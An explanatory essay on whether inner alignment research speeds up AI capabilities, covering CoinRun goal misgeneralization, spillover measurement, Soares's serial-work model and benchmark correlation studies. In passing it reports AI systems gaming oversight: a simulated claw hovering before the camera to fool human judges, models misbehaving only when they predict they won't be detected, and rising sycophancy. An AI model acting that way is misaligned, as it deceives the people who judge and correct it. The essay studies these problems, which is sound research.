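# Capability spillover from research on how training shapes learned goals

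## The question and its terms

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers work on what to train a system for, while others work on which goals a system ends up with after training and why, a branch called inner alignment research. Both groups want to make AI safer, but people can also use a better understanding of training to build more capable systems. Researchers in the field disagree about how much their own findings contribute to this.

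The disagreement has practical consequences when a researcher must decide whether to publish a result. Suppose a safety researcher finds that one kind of training data makes a model's goals carry over more reliably to new situations. Other safety researchers could use the finding, but so could a company that only wants its product to work better. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an essay about the neighbouring field that studies how trained networks compute, favours publication as long as the work doesn't advance capabilities more than alignment, but says this is often hard to predict. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* compares how much effort others would put into using the technique for capabilities, and with what results, if the author published it and if the author never did.

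Capability spillover is any increase that safety research causes in what AI systems can do or how fast they improve. The question is whether inner alignment research causes more spillover than other alignment research, and whether researchers could do it without causing any.

### How training works

A modern AI model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a loss, a formula that scores how wrong the model's outputs are, and an algorithm changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, and higher is better. The model acts, and the algorithm makes the actions that earn reward more likely.

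Language models are usually trained in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, and picks up a great deal of factual knowledge. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model towards the behaviour its developers want, either by having it imitate examples or by reinforcement learning. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use this sequence as their working model of how a developer might one day build an AI with general human-level skill.

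A model can also improve at a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating sums such as x + y − 3. Each sample had exactly two unknowns, and in each the computer asked the user for the missing values before it answered. Gopher learned the procedure well enough to handle sums with one or three unknowns. But it also learned to ask for values when none were missing, which nobody had meant to teach it. For example, when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?"

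### Outer and inner alignment

The terms come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the criterion that a training algorithm uses to choose between possible models the base objective. In practice, this is the loss or the reward. They argue that training will sometimes produce a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call this internal objective the mesa-objective (*mesa* is Greek for "below"). It is whatever objective training found that performed well in the training environment, not one that a programmer wrote.

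The outer alignment problem is closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, while the inner alignment problem is closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

This definition of inner alignment is narrow because it applies only to models that run an internal search, and behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model does. Usage has since loosened. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than the overseer, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models don't generalize in misaligned ways. Generalization here means how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on. Hubinger adds that developers have already encountered the inner problem, in models that behaved well during training for the wrong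 reasons, but have not yet really encountered the outer one.

The looser sense is better for asking about spillover because it fits the experiments people now run. Inner alignment research here means work on which goals and dispositions a model acquires under a given training process, and why. A learned goal is whatever the trained model's behaviour is directed at, whether or not the model performs any search internally.

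### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example of a wrong learned goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

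The agent remained competent because training had required a general skill at running and jumping. A program generates each CoinRun level afresh, so the obstacles differ every time, and an agent that had only memorized a string of moves would have died on the next level. The coin, however, was always at the right-hand end during training. Reaching the coin and getting to the right-hand end therefore earned the same 10 points at the same moment, so no reward favoured one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that in such a tie training tends to settle on whichever goal is easier to learn, which here seems to have been moving right.

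To test whether the agent had learned to head for the wall, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, and they define it formally. Let R be the reward the developers intended and R′ a different reward that the agent appears to be optimizing. For a path τ that the agent takes through the new environment, they compare two probabilities:

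p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The sum for p_agt runs over possible goals, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand (η), and gives the chance that something pursuing one of those goals would take path τ. The sum for p_dev does the same for "devices", mechanisms that follow fixed rules and pursue no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ), meaning that its behavior looks more like that of something pursuing a goal than that of a device. The sums are too large to compute for a game like CoinRun. In a small grid world, where the sums can be computed, an agent that walked steadily to the goal's old location counted as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and one that got lost with probability 0.07.

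A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the CoinRun agent's training and found that the agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent still picked it up in 55.50%, because a coin often lies in the path of anything that crosses the level. *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

An outer failure can produce a high score because the reward itself is wrong. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that earned reward when human judges thought it had grasped a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only looked like it was grasping the ball, and it scored well. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, so its failure showed up as a low score.

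CoinRun also illustrates the spillover worry on a small scale. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. They were studying a safety problem, but anyone could use their finding about training data to train an agent that collects more coins. Measured by score, the change made the agent more capable. But Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if a little tuning would get it to perform the task well, and by that standard the agent probably had the ability all along, since it could already cross the whole level.

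### Objections to the distinction

Some prominent alignment researchers doubt that the field's problems divide this way. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano said that one generally can't look at a system and identify which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He sees the terms as describing one kind of plan, in which developers first find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that adopts it. Other plans may not have these steps. Even where the terms apply, he expects that the techniques that eventually work won't divide into separate sets for each problem.

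Alex Turner goes further in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Turner thinks it is a mistake to require that a loss express what developers want, and a second mistake to require that the model then care about that loss. Turner compares a loss to a chisel, a tool that needn't look like the statue it shapes. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer uses the treat to shape the dog's later behaviour and has no interest in lifted paws themselves. On this view, the hard problem is to learn how training signals produce the motives a network ends up with.

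Individual failures are also hard to classify. Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), separates failures due mainly to wrong training rewards from those due mainly to a model's built-in bias towards some solutions over others, but acknowledges that both contribute to every action a model takes. John Wentworth argues in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that if training successfully optimized its objective, any failure to carry over from training to deployment is an outer failure. By that definition, even the CoinRun failure becomes an outer failure, since the agent did very well on its training levels and the fault lay in the choice of levels.

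These objections seriously weaken the 2019 definitions, but they have less force against the looser sense of inner alignment research. Turner rejects the aim of making a model pursue its loss and asks instead how training signals shape what a network learns, which is also the subject of inner alignment research in the looser sense. Turner's argument does weaken the case for treating the study of rewards as a separate subject, because on Turner's account a reward matters only through its effect on the network. Despite these doubts, Christiano finds it useful to specialize on one side of the split for the length of a research project.

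That last point suggests we can keep the terms if we use them to classify studies, rather than systems or failures, by what they vary and what they measure. A study is outer if it varies the objective and measures how well the objective captures what people want. It is inner if it holds the objective fixed, varies something else about training, and measures what the model acquires. A study that changes the objective and also measures what carries over to situations where the objective never applied is mixed. The CoinRun experiment is inner by this rule, whether or not one accepts Wentworth's argument, because the reward stayed the same while the placement of the coin varied, and the researchers measured where the agent went.

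Recent studies are fairly easy to classify. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) is an inner study. It trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, before the usual fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), also an inner study, trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch with the usual text-prediction objective, but varied how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effect shrank but did not vanish after further training. A 2026 OpenAI study is a mixed case. Its researchers rewarded beneficial behaviour in a single domain, which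 is a choice about what to train for, and then measured whether alignment improved in unrelated domains.

The rule is harder to apply to training data. If developers fine-tune a model to imitate good answers, the answers are effectively the objective, and choosing better ones is outer work. Strictly, the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* are also part of an objective, since the model trains to predict them. It still seems right to call that study inner, because it measured the model's own conduct, while the loss scored only text prediction. Another reader might classify it as mixed.

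### Two claims

The worry about inner alignment research contains two claims that are easy to run together.

One claim is that inner alignment research yields stronger capability levers than outer alignment research does. A lever is a training or design choice, such as one about data, reward or architecture, whose effect a finding makes predictable. For example, randomizing 2% of the levels in CoinRun is a lever. Supporting the comparison requires a list of findings from each field that helped people build stronger systems, with training from human feedback on the outer list, and a fair way to measure spillover from both.

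The other claim is that understanding training is inherently dual-use, meaning it can be used both to make AI systems safer and to make them more capable, whatever the researcher intended. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* quotes a definition from the forum LessWrong that shows why people find this plausible. It describes inner alignment as the problem of aiming AI optimizers at "any objective function at all", so a method that solved it would work equally well for a safe objective and a merely profitable one. In 2025, Hubinger called for a "generalization science" that could predict from a training setup how a model will generalize, which anyone could likewise use, whatever their aim.

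CoinRun gives some reason for doubt, because the agent acted competently but pursued the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues describe how this gap could widen. If an agent plans with a learned model of the world and judges its plans with a learned but biased estimate of reward, improving its model of the world will make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. So some gains in capability do not improve a system's goals. The claim of inherent dual use concerns the reverse, that anything learned about how training sets goals would be of some use for capability.

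Either claim could be true without the other. Understanding training could be dual-use even if outer research spills over just as much as inner research. Or inner research might have the worse record only because of the topics its researchers picked, in which case they could pick others. If the dual use is inherent, changing topics within the field won't remove the risk, and researchers will have to weigh the benefits of each result against its spillover.

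## What counts as spillover and how to compare it

Comparing inner with outer alignment research requires a measure of spillover, and the most natural unit is time. Suppose a capability arrives on date t₁, and would have arrived on a later date t₀ if nobody had made a certain safety finding. For that capability,

spillover of the finding = t₀ − t₁

We can observe t₁ but never t₀, so any claim about spillover includes a guess about what other people would have done without the finding.

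On this definition, a strong lever can have a tiny spillover. For example, placing the coins randomly in CoinRun probably had little spillover, because anyone who wanted an agent to collect coins would have seen it run past them and would probably have tried the same fix soon afterwards. Nate Soares, of the AI safety non-profit MIRI, similarly argues that mainstream work is unlikely to speed up AI progress by much, because someone else would probably have had the same idea a few months or years later. He thinks unusual work is less likely to speed up progress at all, but could have a large effect if it does.

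Charlie Steiner argues in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* that safety researchers' findings can matter to capabilities even though the researchers are few. Steiner estimates that around 300,000 people work on AI and around 300 on alignment, but thinks the larger figure is the wrong comparison. Someone studying robustness, meaning how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs, is competing with the researchers who wrote the 50 or so papers on that subject at ICML 2022, a major machine learning conference. Few of them had very advanced AI in mind, and Steiner guesses that the effective number of competitors is about ten. That number is little more than a hunch, but the method seems right, since t₀ depends only on people who might have made the same finding.

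### Three routes from a finding to a capability

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan distinguish three ways safety work can advance capabilities, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Sometimes the work yields a direct insight, a change that itself makes models better. Researchers can show that a change does this by training two models on the same data with the same computing budget, one with the change and one without. They would then need to estimate how soon somebody else would have found the change. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable.

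A finding can also motivate someone else's capability work. Hobbhahn and Chan cite two papers whose authors confirmed that they drew on research into induction heads, a mechanism inside language models. Dated notes and drafts would help show where such an idea came from. It would help even more to know whether and when groups that had never read the safety paper arrived at the same design.

Finally, safety researchers build tools that capability researchers can use. If a tool reliably showed whether a network had learned a certain concept, developers could fine-tune the network for that concept in fewer attempts. The best evidence would come from giving the tool to some development teams but not others and comparing how fast they worked. Only AI companies are well placed to run such a trial.

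Counting citations would be much easier, but researchers cite a lot of work that hardly affected them. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) asked thousands of authors how much particular references had influenced their research choices. They said 53.6% of the references had a minor influence at most. The chance of a major influence was 6.2% for a reference with a single citation and 20.6% for one with 10,000. If machine learning is similar, a capability paper that cites a safety result, even a famous one, probably doesn't owe its central idea to that result.

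An acknowledgement or an author's statement is better evidence of influence, but it still doesn't establish t₀, because an author who truthfully credits a safety paper with an idea might have found it elsewhere a month later. A lack of citations doesn't prove much either, because a company that builds a finding into a product needn't cite anything.

### Three meanings of "more"

To say that inner alignment research causes more spillover than outer could be a claim about the total so far, about the amount per unit of research effort, or about the largest effect that a single finding might have. If finding i brings capabilities forward by sᵢ months and took eᵢ person-years of work, the total is Σsᵢ and the rate is Σsᵢ / Σeᵢ, while the third reading concerns the biggest value sᵢ could plausibly take. (Adding up months is a simplification, since two findings may speed up the same thing.)

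Total spillover tends to be higher for older and better-staffed fields. It's the right figure for judging past work, but it's of little help to someone choosing a project, who needs to know how much spillover another year of work would produce.

Dividing spillover by effort corrects for a field's headcount but not for its maturity. Hobbhahn and Chan think the capability potential of interpretability is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, so interpretability may have produced little spillover so far only because it isn't yet good enough to be useful for either. The same could be true of inner alignment research. Effort is also hard to count. AI companies employ many people to train models on human feedback, and outer alignment research will have a much lower spillover rate if we count them all as safety researchers than if we count only the few who invented the methods.

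The third reading matters because a few findings probably account for most of the effect. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that someone who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will also be harmless. A small field's record is especially weak evidence of its risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that one safety finding in 200 has a very large spillover, whichever field it comes from. A field with 50 findings then has a 22% chance of having produced at least one, and a field with 500 has a 92% chance. The larger field would look more dangerous even though the risk per finding was the same.

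Secrecy distorts all three, because companies have the most reason to withhold the findings that help them most. The public record therefore probably misses some of the largest effects. It is likely to be least complete for research close to products, which currently includes much of the work on human feedback.

### Steiner's tech tree

Even a perfect measure of spillover wouldn't settle whether a finding was worth making, because that depends on what other people do with it. Steiner models this as a game on a tech tree, a map on which each technology makes others easier to reach. Some nodes are superintelligent AI, and each of these turns out either well or badly. As soon as researchers unlock one, the hastiest start to build it. Some players want to learn as much as possible, some want profit, and some want the shortest path to superintelligence, good or bad. The player who cares about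 safety has to get everyone to a good node before anyone unlocks a bad one.

In this model, a technology is good if getting it for free would improve the chances of winning, given the state of the game and how the others play. Research is dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad technologies later on. This differs from the usual sense, in which nuclear technology is dual-use because it can produce electricity or bombs, regardless of who else is playing. People in alignment often use the term differently too, for a technique that improves both alignment and capabilities today, but such a technique could leave the chances of a good outcome unchanged.

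Steiner also distinguishes inherent from instrumental dual use. Dual use is inherent when other people want the research for its intended purpose, as when a company uses an alignment method to make its product follow instructions. It is instrumental when they want only one component of an alignment plan, such as robustness. Inherent dual use worries Steiner somewhat less, because a method good enough to make dangerous AI feasible may also be good enough to make safe AI. But inherent dual use could still make bigger systems more valuable to build before anyone knows how to build them safely. Steiner worries more about unlocking entirely new capabilities than about making existing products 5% better, and a simple count of months can fail to reflect that difference.

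### Serial and parallel research

Researchers whose work has some spillover often defend it by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares rejects this defence in most cases, using a toy model to show why. Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in five years by working in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which extra staff can't shorten. Even with unlimited people, the work takes 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24 years, even if the same discovery completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

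Soares thinks the people who claim two units of alignment progress for one of capabilities are usually making progress on parallel work, which many people can do at once, while shortening the time left for serial work, which has to happen in sequence. Observing how current systems behave is fairly parallel. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimization is more serial, and Soares suspects it may take a new generation of researchers, as has happened in mathematics and physics. Inner alignment research includes both kinds. Hundreds of teams could each vary the training data and record what a model learns, but a theory of why training produces one goal rather than another might need years of thought by a few people.

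The model's conclusion depends heavily on its numbers. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, because the serial work would still finish in time. Soares made up the 25 years for illustration and describes the real situation as more complex. A more serious objection is that capable AI systems might do some of the serial thinking themselves, faster than people. In that case, capability progress would shorten the serial work as well as the time available for it. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to use systems at any given level before better ones replace them.

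### An example with invented numbers

Suppose finding A brings alignment forward by 2 months and capabilities by 1 month, while finding B brings them forward by 0.5 and 0.1 months. To apply Soares's point, define slack as the time until AGI minus the time the remaining serial work will take. A finding adds to slack by shortening the serial work and subtracts from it by bringing AGI closer.

| | Finding A | Finding B |
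|---|---|---|
| Alignment brought forward | 2 months | 0.5 months |
| Capabilities brought forward | 1 month | 0.1 months |
| Ratio | 2 | 5 |
| Net difference | +1 month | +0.4 months |
| Change in slack if the alignment gain is all parallel | −1 month | −0.1 months |
| Change in slack if the alignment gain is all serial | +1 month | +0.4 months |

B has the better ratio, but A has the larger net difference. Someone who can make only one of the two findings and counts every month of alignment work equally should prefer A. But if findings like B are plentiful and their effects add up, four of them would bring alignment forward by the same 2 months as A and capabilities by only 0.4 months.

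Soares's point changes the ranking. If the alignment gains are all parallel, both findings do harm, and A does ten times as much as B. More generally, let f be the share of each alignment gain that shortens the serial work. Slack then changes by 2f − 1 months for A and by 0.5f − 0.1 months for B. A therefore does good only if f is above 0.5, and B only if f is above 0.2. A is better than B only if f is above 0.6. The ratio is therefore more useful than it first appears, because a finding with a high ratio can be worthwhile even if little of its benefit is serial.

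### Attempts at measurement

Nobody has numbers like these for real findings, but researchers can check their own work for signs of spillover. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that safety researchers measure how a new method affects both a safety metric and a measure of general ability, such as image recognition accuracy. They call any gain in general ability a capabilities externality, and want safety research to improve the balance between safety and general ability or, more cautiously, to avoid externalities.

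Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a questionnaire for researchers writing safety papers. Respondents explain how the work improves safety more than it improves capabilities (question 9), then play devil's advocate and describe a way it could hasten capabilities (question 10). To identify obvious externalities, they state whether the work advances tasks that capability researchers already pursue (question 11) or general goals such as planning, efficiency and helpfulness (question 12). They also state whether general cognitive ability or education predicts the same skill in people (question 13), since such a skill may just reflect general intelligence. Question 14 covers whether the safety gain comes along with other capabilities or as a result of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider it unnecessary to improve safety by advancing capabilities, because progress in machine learning has already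 given safety researchers plenty to work on.

The questions identify both kinds of work. The CoinRun finding would get a yes to question 12, whose list of general goals includes sequential decision making. Training from human feedback would too, because the list also includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. No single answer is meant to be decisive. The proposed measurements can detect only direct insights, because a paper's own results won't show whether it inspires someone else's work a year later.

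The best-known attempt to measure how safety and capabilities relate came two years later, from a team that included both authors. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's safety, really measure anything other than general ability. They took scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. From the resulting table B, they computed the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It captured 70.8% of the variation. Each model i then got a single capabilities score:

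capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the safety score. This correlation depends only on how the two scores rank the models, so 100% means the rankings are identical.

The paper's two alignment benchmarks both measure how much people, or a model standing in for them, like a chatbot's answers. Their correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Two datasets used in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%. A benchmark for resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a correlation of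 −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. About half of all the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

Judging by these figures, outer research seems more entangled with capability than inner research, since human preferences and oversight are outer topics and sycophancy is a disposition. But Ren and colleagues didn't test any benchmark of goal misgeneralization. They mention it only in a list of "dubious intuitive arguments" for working on alignment, and conclude from the two chatbot benchmarks that many of the distinctions in such arguments make no difference in practice. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The CoinRun agent kept its skill but lost its goal in a controlled experiment, and a correlation between chatbot rankings cannot overturn that result. Ren and colleagues have better support for their claim that if such failures persist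 in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

More importantly for spillover, a correlation across models shows how a safety score changes as models get better, whereas spillover is the effect of safety research on capability. MT-Bench scores correlate just as strongly with the amount of computation used in training (79.8%), but that doesn't imply that research on MT-Bench makes computers cheaper. The Brier score is one measure of calibration, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because it also rewards being right. Yet Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. A technique could therefore improve a highly correlated safety score without adding any capability. Conversely, research on sycophancy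 could accidentally lead to a cheaper way to train models.

Later studies have found weaker or less stable links. In 2025, some of the same researchers released *The MASK Benchmark*, which tests whether models lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with each other, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Two benchmarks that scored answers in the same way also tended to agree more than two that were meant to measure the same thing.

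*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the choice of models. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, knowledge scores correlated at +0.60 with success at practical tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, although the data were too noisy to show that the relationship had changed. An apparent trade-off of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, seen in seven models, disappeared in a sample of 18. The team states that none of its results are causal.

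A better measure of spillover would compare studies rather than models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a 2026 analysis, takes this approach to the reverse question of how much safety research depends on advanced AI. It used a language model to judge 477 safety papers and posts. Only 2.7% needed the most capable models of their day for their central result, though stronger models materially helped another 32.9%. Someone could apply the same method to capability papers and ask how many needed a safety finding, but they would face the same difficulties. The author checked ten of the model's labels by hand and agreed with only five, although the disagreements were small. The dataset also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where much of the spillover would occur.

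## The argument that understanding training is inherently dual-use

Nobody has measured spillover well enough to compare fields, so people who think that understanding training is inherently dual-use rely on an argument about what such understanding consists of. It has four premises:

1. A model's goals and its abilities come from the same training process.
2. Developers who know how data, reward and starting point determine the result of training can choose them to get a result they want.
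3. This knowledge works for any result, whoever wants it.
4. More people are looking for capability than for safety, and capability is easier to measure.

If all four are true, people will use knowledge about training to make AI systems more capable, even if the researchers who found it cared only about safety.

The logic is easier to see in symbols. Let F be the function that turns training choices into a trained model:

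model = F(data, reward, starting weights)

Someone who knew F, the function from training choices to the resulting model, could use it to search for the choices that score highest on any measure U of that model, whether U measures honesty or revenue. But even if every premise holds, the argument doesn't establish whether a finding about F would bring a capability forward by a year or by a few hours.

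### Do goals and abilities share an origin?

Developers don't have one procedure for giving a model goals and another for giving it capabilities. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that structure in the training data shapes the algorithms inside a model, which in turn determine its behavior. On this account, current alignment methods program a model indirectly, through the design of its training data, and a method for teaching a model chemistry would do the same.

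Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give this idea a mathematical form. Ordinary learning theory asks whether a model that does well on its training examples will do well on new examples. They ask whether a model that meets the requirements it trained on will also meet requirements it has never encountered. Their example is a self-driving car. Nobody can write "drive safely and comfortably" as a single formula, but engineers can write many narrower requirements, such as coming to a full stop at stop signs. Each requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of situations in which it applies, and a threshold τ for how much loss is acceptable. If 𝒯 is the whole population of requirements, a model h should minimize

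P_{(ℓ, D, τ) ∼ 𝒯} [ E_{x ∼ D} ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

which is the chance that h violates a requirement drawn at random. The threshold matters because a model gains nothing by beating it. A car that already imitates routine human driving well enough can't make up for hitting obstacles by imitating it even better.

The framework also provides a test. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a developer wants to check that a finished model misses no more than 5% of requirements by over 0.1. According to one of the paper's theorems, the developer need only draw 120 fresh requirements and test the model on 35 fresh examples of each. A model that falls short of the standard has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120.

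This mathematics does not distinguish goals from skills. 𝒯 could include both "arrive on time" and "stop at stop signs", and the theorems would still hold. That is good support for the view that goals and skills have a common origin, but it doesn't yet give anyone a way to shape either. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on the training requirements will extend to others, which is what a capability researcher would most like to know. Their guarantees also hold only for the chosen population of requirements, which may fail to capture what people want.

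In CoinRun, the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. This is compatible with the premise that goals and abilities come from one process, since two products of one process can still vary separately. But it shows that we can't infer from this premise that whatever we learn about one tells us about the other, an inference people often make without noticing.

### Does understanding let developers choose the result?

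*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* acknowledges that most past capability advances came from high-level insights combined with trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of networks. Trial and error suits capability research because a team can try fifty changes and keep the one that raises the score. It suits safety research much less, because some failures would be too harmful to allow as a way of learning. A detailed understanding of training could therefore plausibly matter more to safety than to capability.

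The usual reply is that understanding has so far been too weak to help either alignment or capabilities, which extends Hobbhahn and Chan's point about interpretability. One researcher whose opinion their essay includes thinks that proper alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This researcher expects knowledge at that level to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because people found today's architectures largely by guesswork and the researcher sees no reason to think they are close to the best that the hardware allows.

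Some people who study training accept that their own work is dual-use. Timaeus, a safety organization founded to study how structure forms inside networks as they train, said at its launch in 2023 that fundamental progress in its field could speed up capabilities development in the medium term.

This reply is hard to test because it accounts for the lack of any effect so far by predicting one later. It also treats understanding as a single quantity, but partial understanding can help safety more than capabilities, or the reverse. If researchers learn that a certain kind of training document occasionally makes models deceptive, a developer can remove those documents without learning how to make the model better at anything. Stephen Casper, another contributor to the essay, adds that techniques for making networks easier to interpret have tended to make them worse at their tasks. The premise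 is probably true of a complete understanding of training, but researchers publish partial findings, and it has to be checked for each one.

### Does the knowledge work for any result?

This claim about F is nearly a tautology. Richard Ngo objects that research never reveals all of F, and that the part a researcher looks for affects who can use it.

Ngo distinguishes the study of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, from the study of the models they produce. Ngo thinks most work on optimizers will mainly help people design better optimizers and reveal little about the resulting models. Ngo also distinguishes average-case from worst-case behaviour. Most machine learning research aims to raise average performance, while alignment researchers worry about misbehaviour that may be very rare and appear only when a model predicts that it won't be detected.

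The driving example shows that a model can do better on average and much worse in rare cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hazards make up one situation in 10,000. Model A's loss is 0.01 lower than model B's on routine roads and 10 higher in hazards. Its average loss is still lower by about 0.009 (0.01 × 0.9999 − 10 × 0.0001), so a team that compares only average loss will choose model A, the more dangerous one. Research into what a model does in hazards would barely change the average loss that team measures.

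Ngo combines the worst-case distinction with a contrast between engineering, science that relates training to behaviour, and science that studies the cognition inside a model. The result is a grid with these central examples:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Training from human feedback | Robustness to hostile inputs |
| Science of behaviour | Science of optimization | Scalable oversight | Containing untrusted models |
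| Science of cognition | Finding human concepts in networks | Mechanistic interpretability | Mathematical theory of agents |

Ngo proposes to call research near the top left capabilities research and research near the bottom right alignment research.

But Ngo's own examples show that work far from the top left can spill over too. Interpretability could let developers get more capable behaviour from a model by altering its internal signals as it runs. Methods for extracting a model's hidden knowledge might give access to facts about proteins that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, has learned but doesn't output. Preventing rare failures also has commercial value, since few people would buy a car that handles hazards badly. So knowledge about training may be usable for any result but more useful for some than for others, and the premise is defensible only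 in that weaker form.

By Ngo's criteria, many inner alignment experiments are closer to capabilities research than their subject suggests. These experiments, including *Alignment Pretraining*, vary the training data and record how often the model misbehaves, which makes them a science of behaviour that usually measures an average. They are still no closer to capabilities research than training from human feedback, which Ngo classes as engineering, so the grid doesn't support the claim that inner alignment research is the more dangerous kind.

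### Will capability researchers be the ones to use it?

Capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by about 1,000 to one, according to Steiner's figures. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated the ratio at about 300 to one, and counted roughly seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of about 400 at the company. Ngo considers such ratios very misleading, because most machine learning research improves performance in some narrow domain and contributes to neither general capabilities nor alignment.

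The difference in measurement may matter more. A team can check within days whether a new data mixture raises a coding score. It could take much longer to find out whether the same mixture gave the model a goal that appears only in unusual circumstances, and the team might never know. So even if a finding is equally relevant to capabilities and learned goals, people are likely to get the capability benefit first.

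One objection is that capability researchers have so many other ways to make progress that one more adds little. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* separates improvements within a paradigm, such as better settings for an existing architecture, from the discovery of a new paradigm. Its author guesses that most interpretability research is of little use for improvements within a paradigm, because researchers can already run and revise experiments faster than interpretability tools could help them. Tools that display the progress of a training run are an exception because they shorten that cycle directly. The author is less sure about new paradigms. Capability researchers might ignore interpretability for years, notice one result that improves performance, and then find that the field is a better source of ideas than their old methods. Even then, the spillover could be smaller than it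 appears, because they would have made progress with the old methods too.

A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* makes a similar point about architectures. The commenter argues that almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose their advantage once developers scale up, so few of these ideas matter, but accepts that a single one that kept its advantage could have a very large impact.

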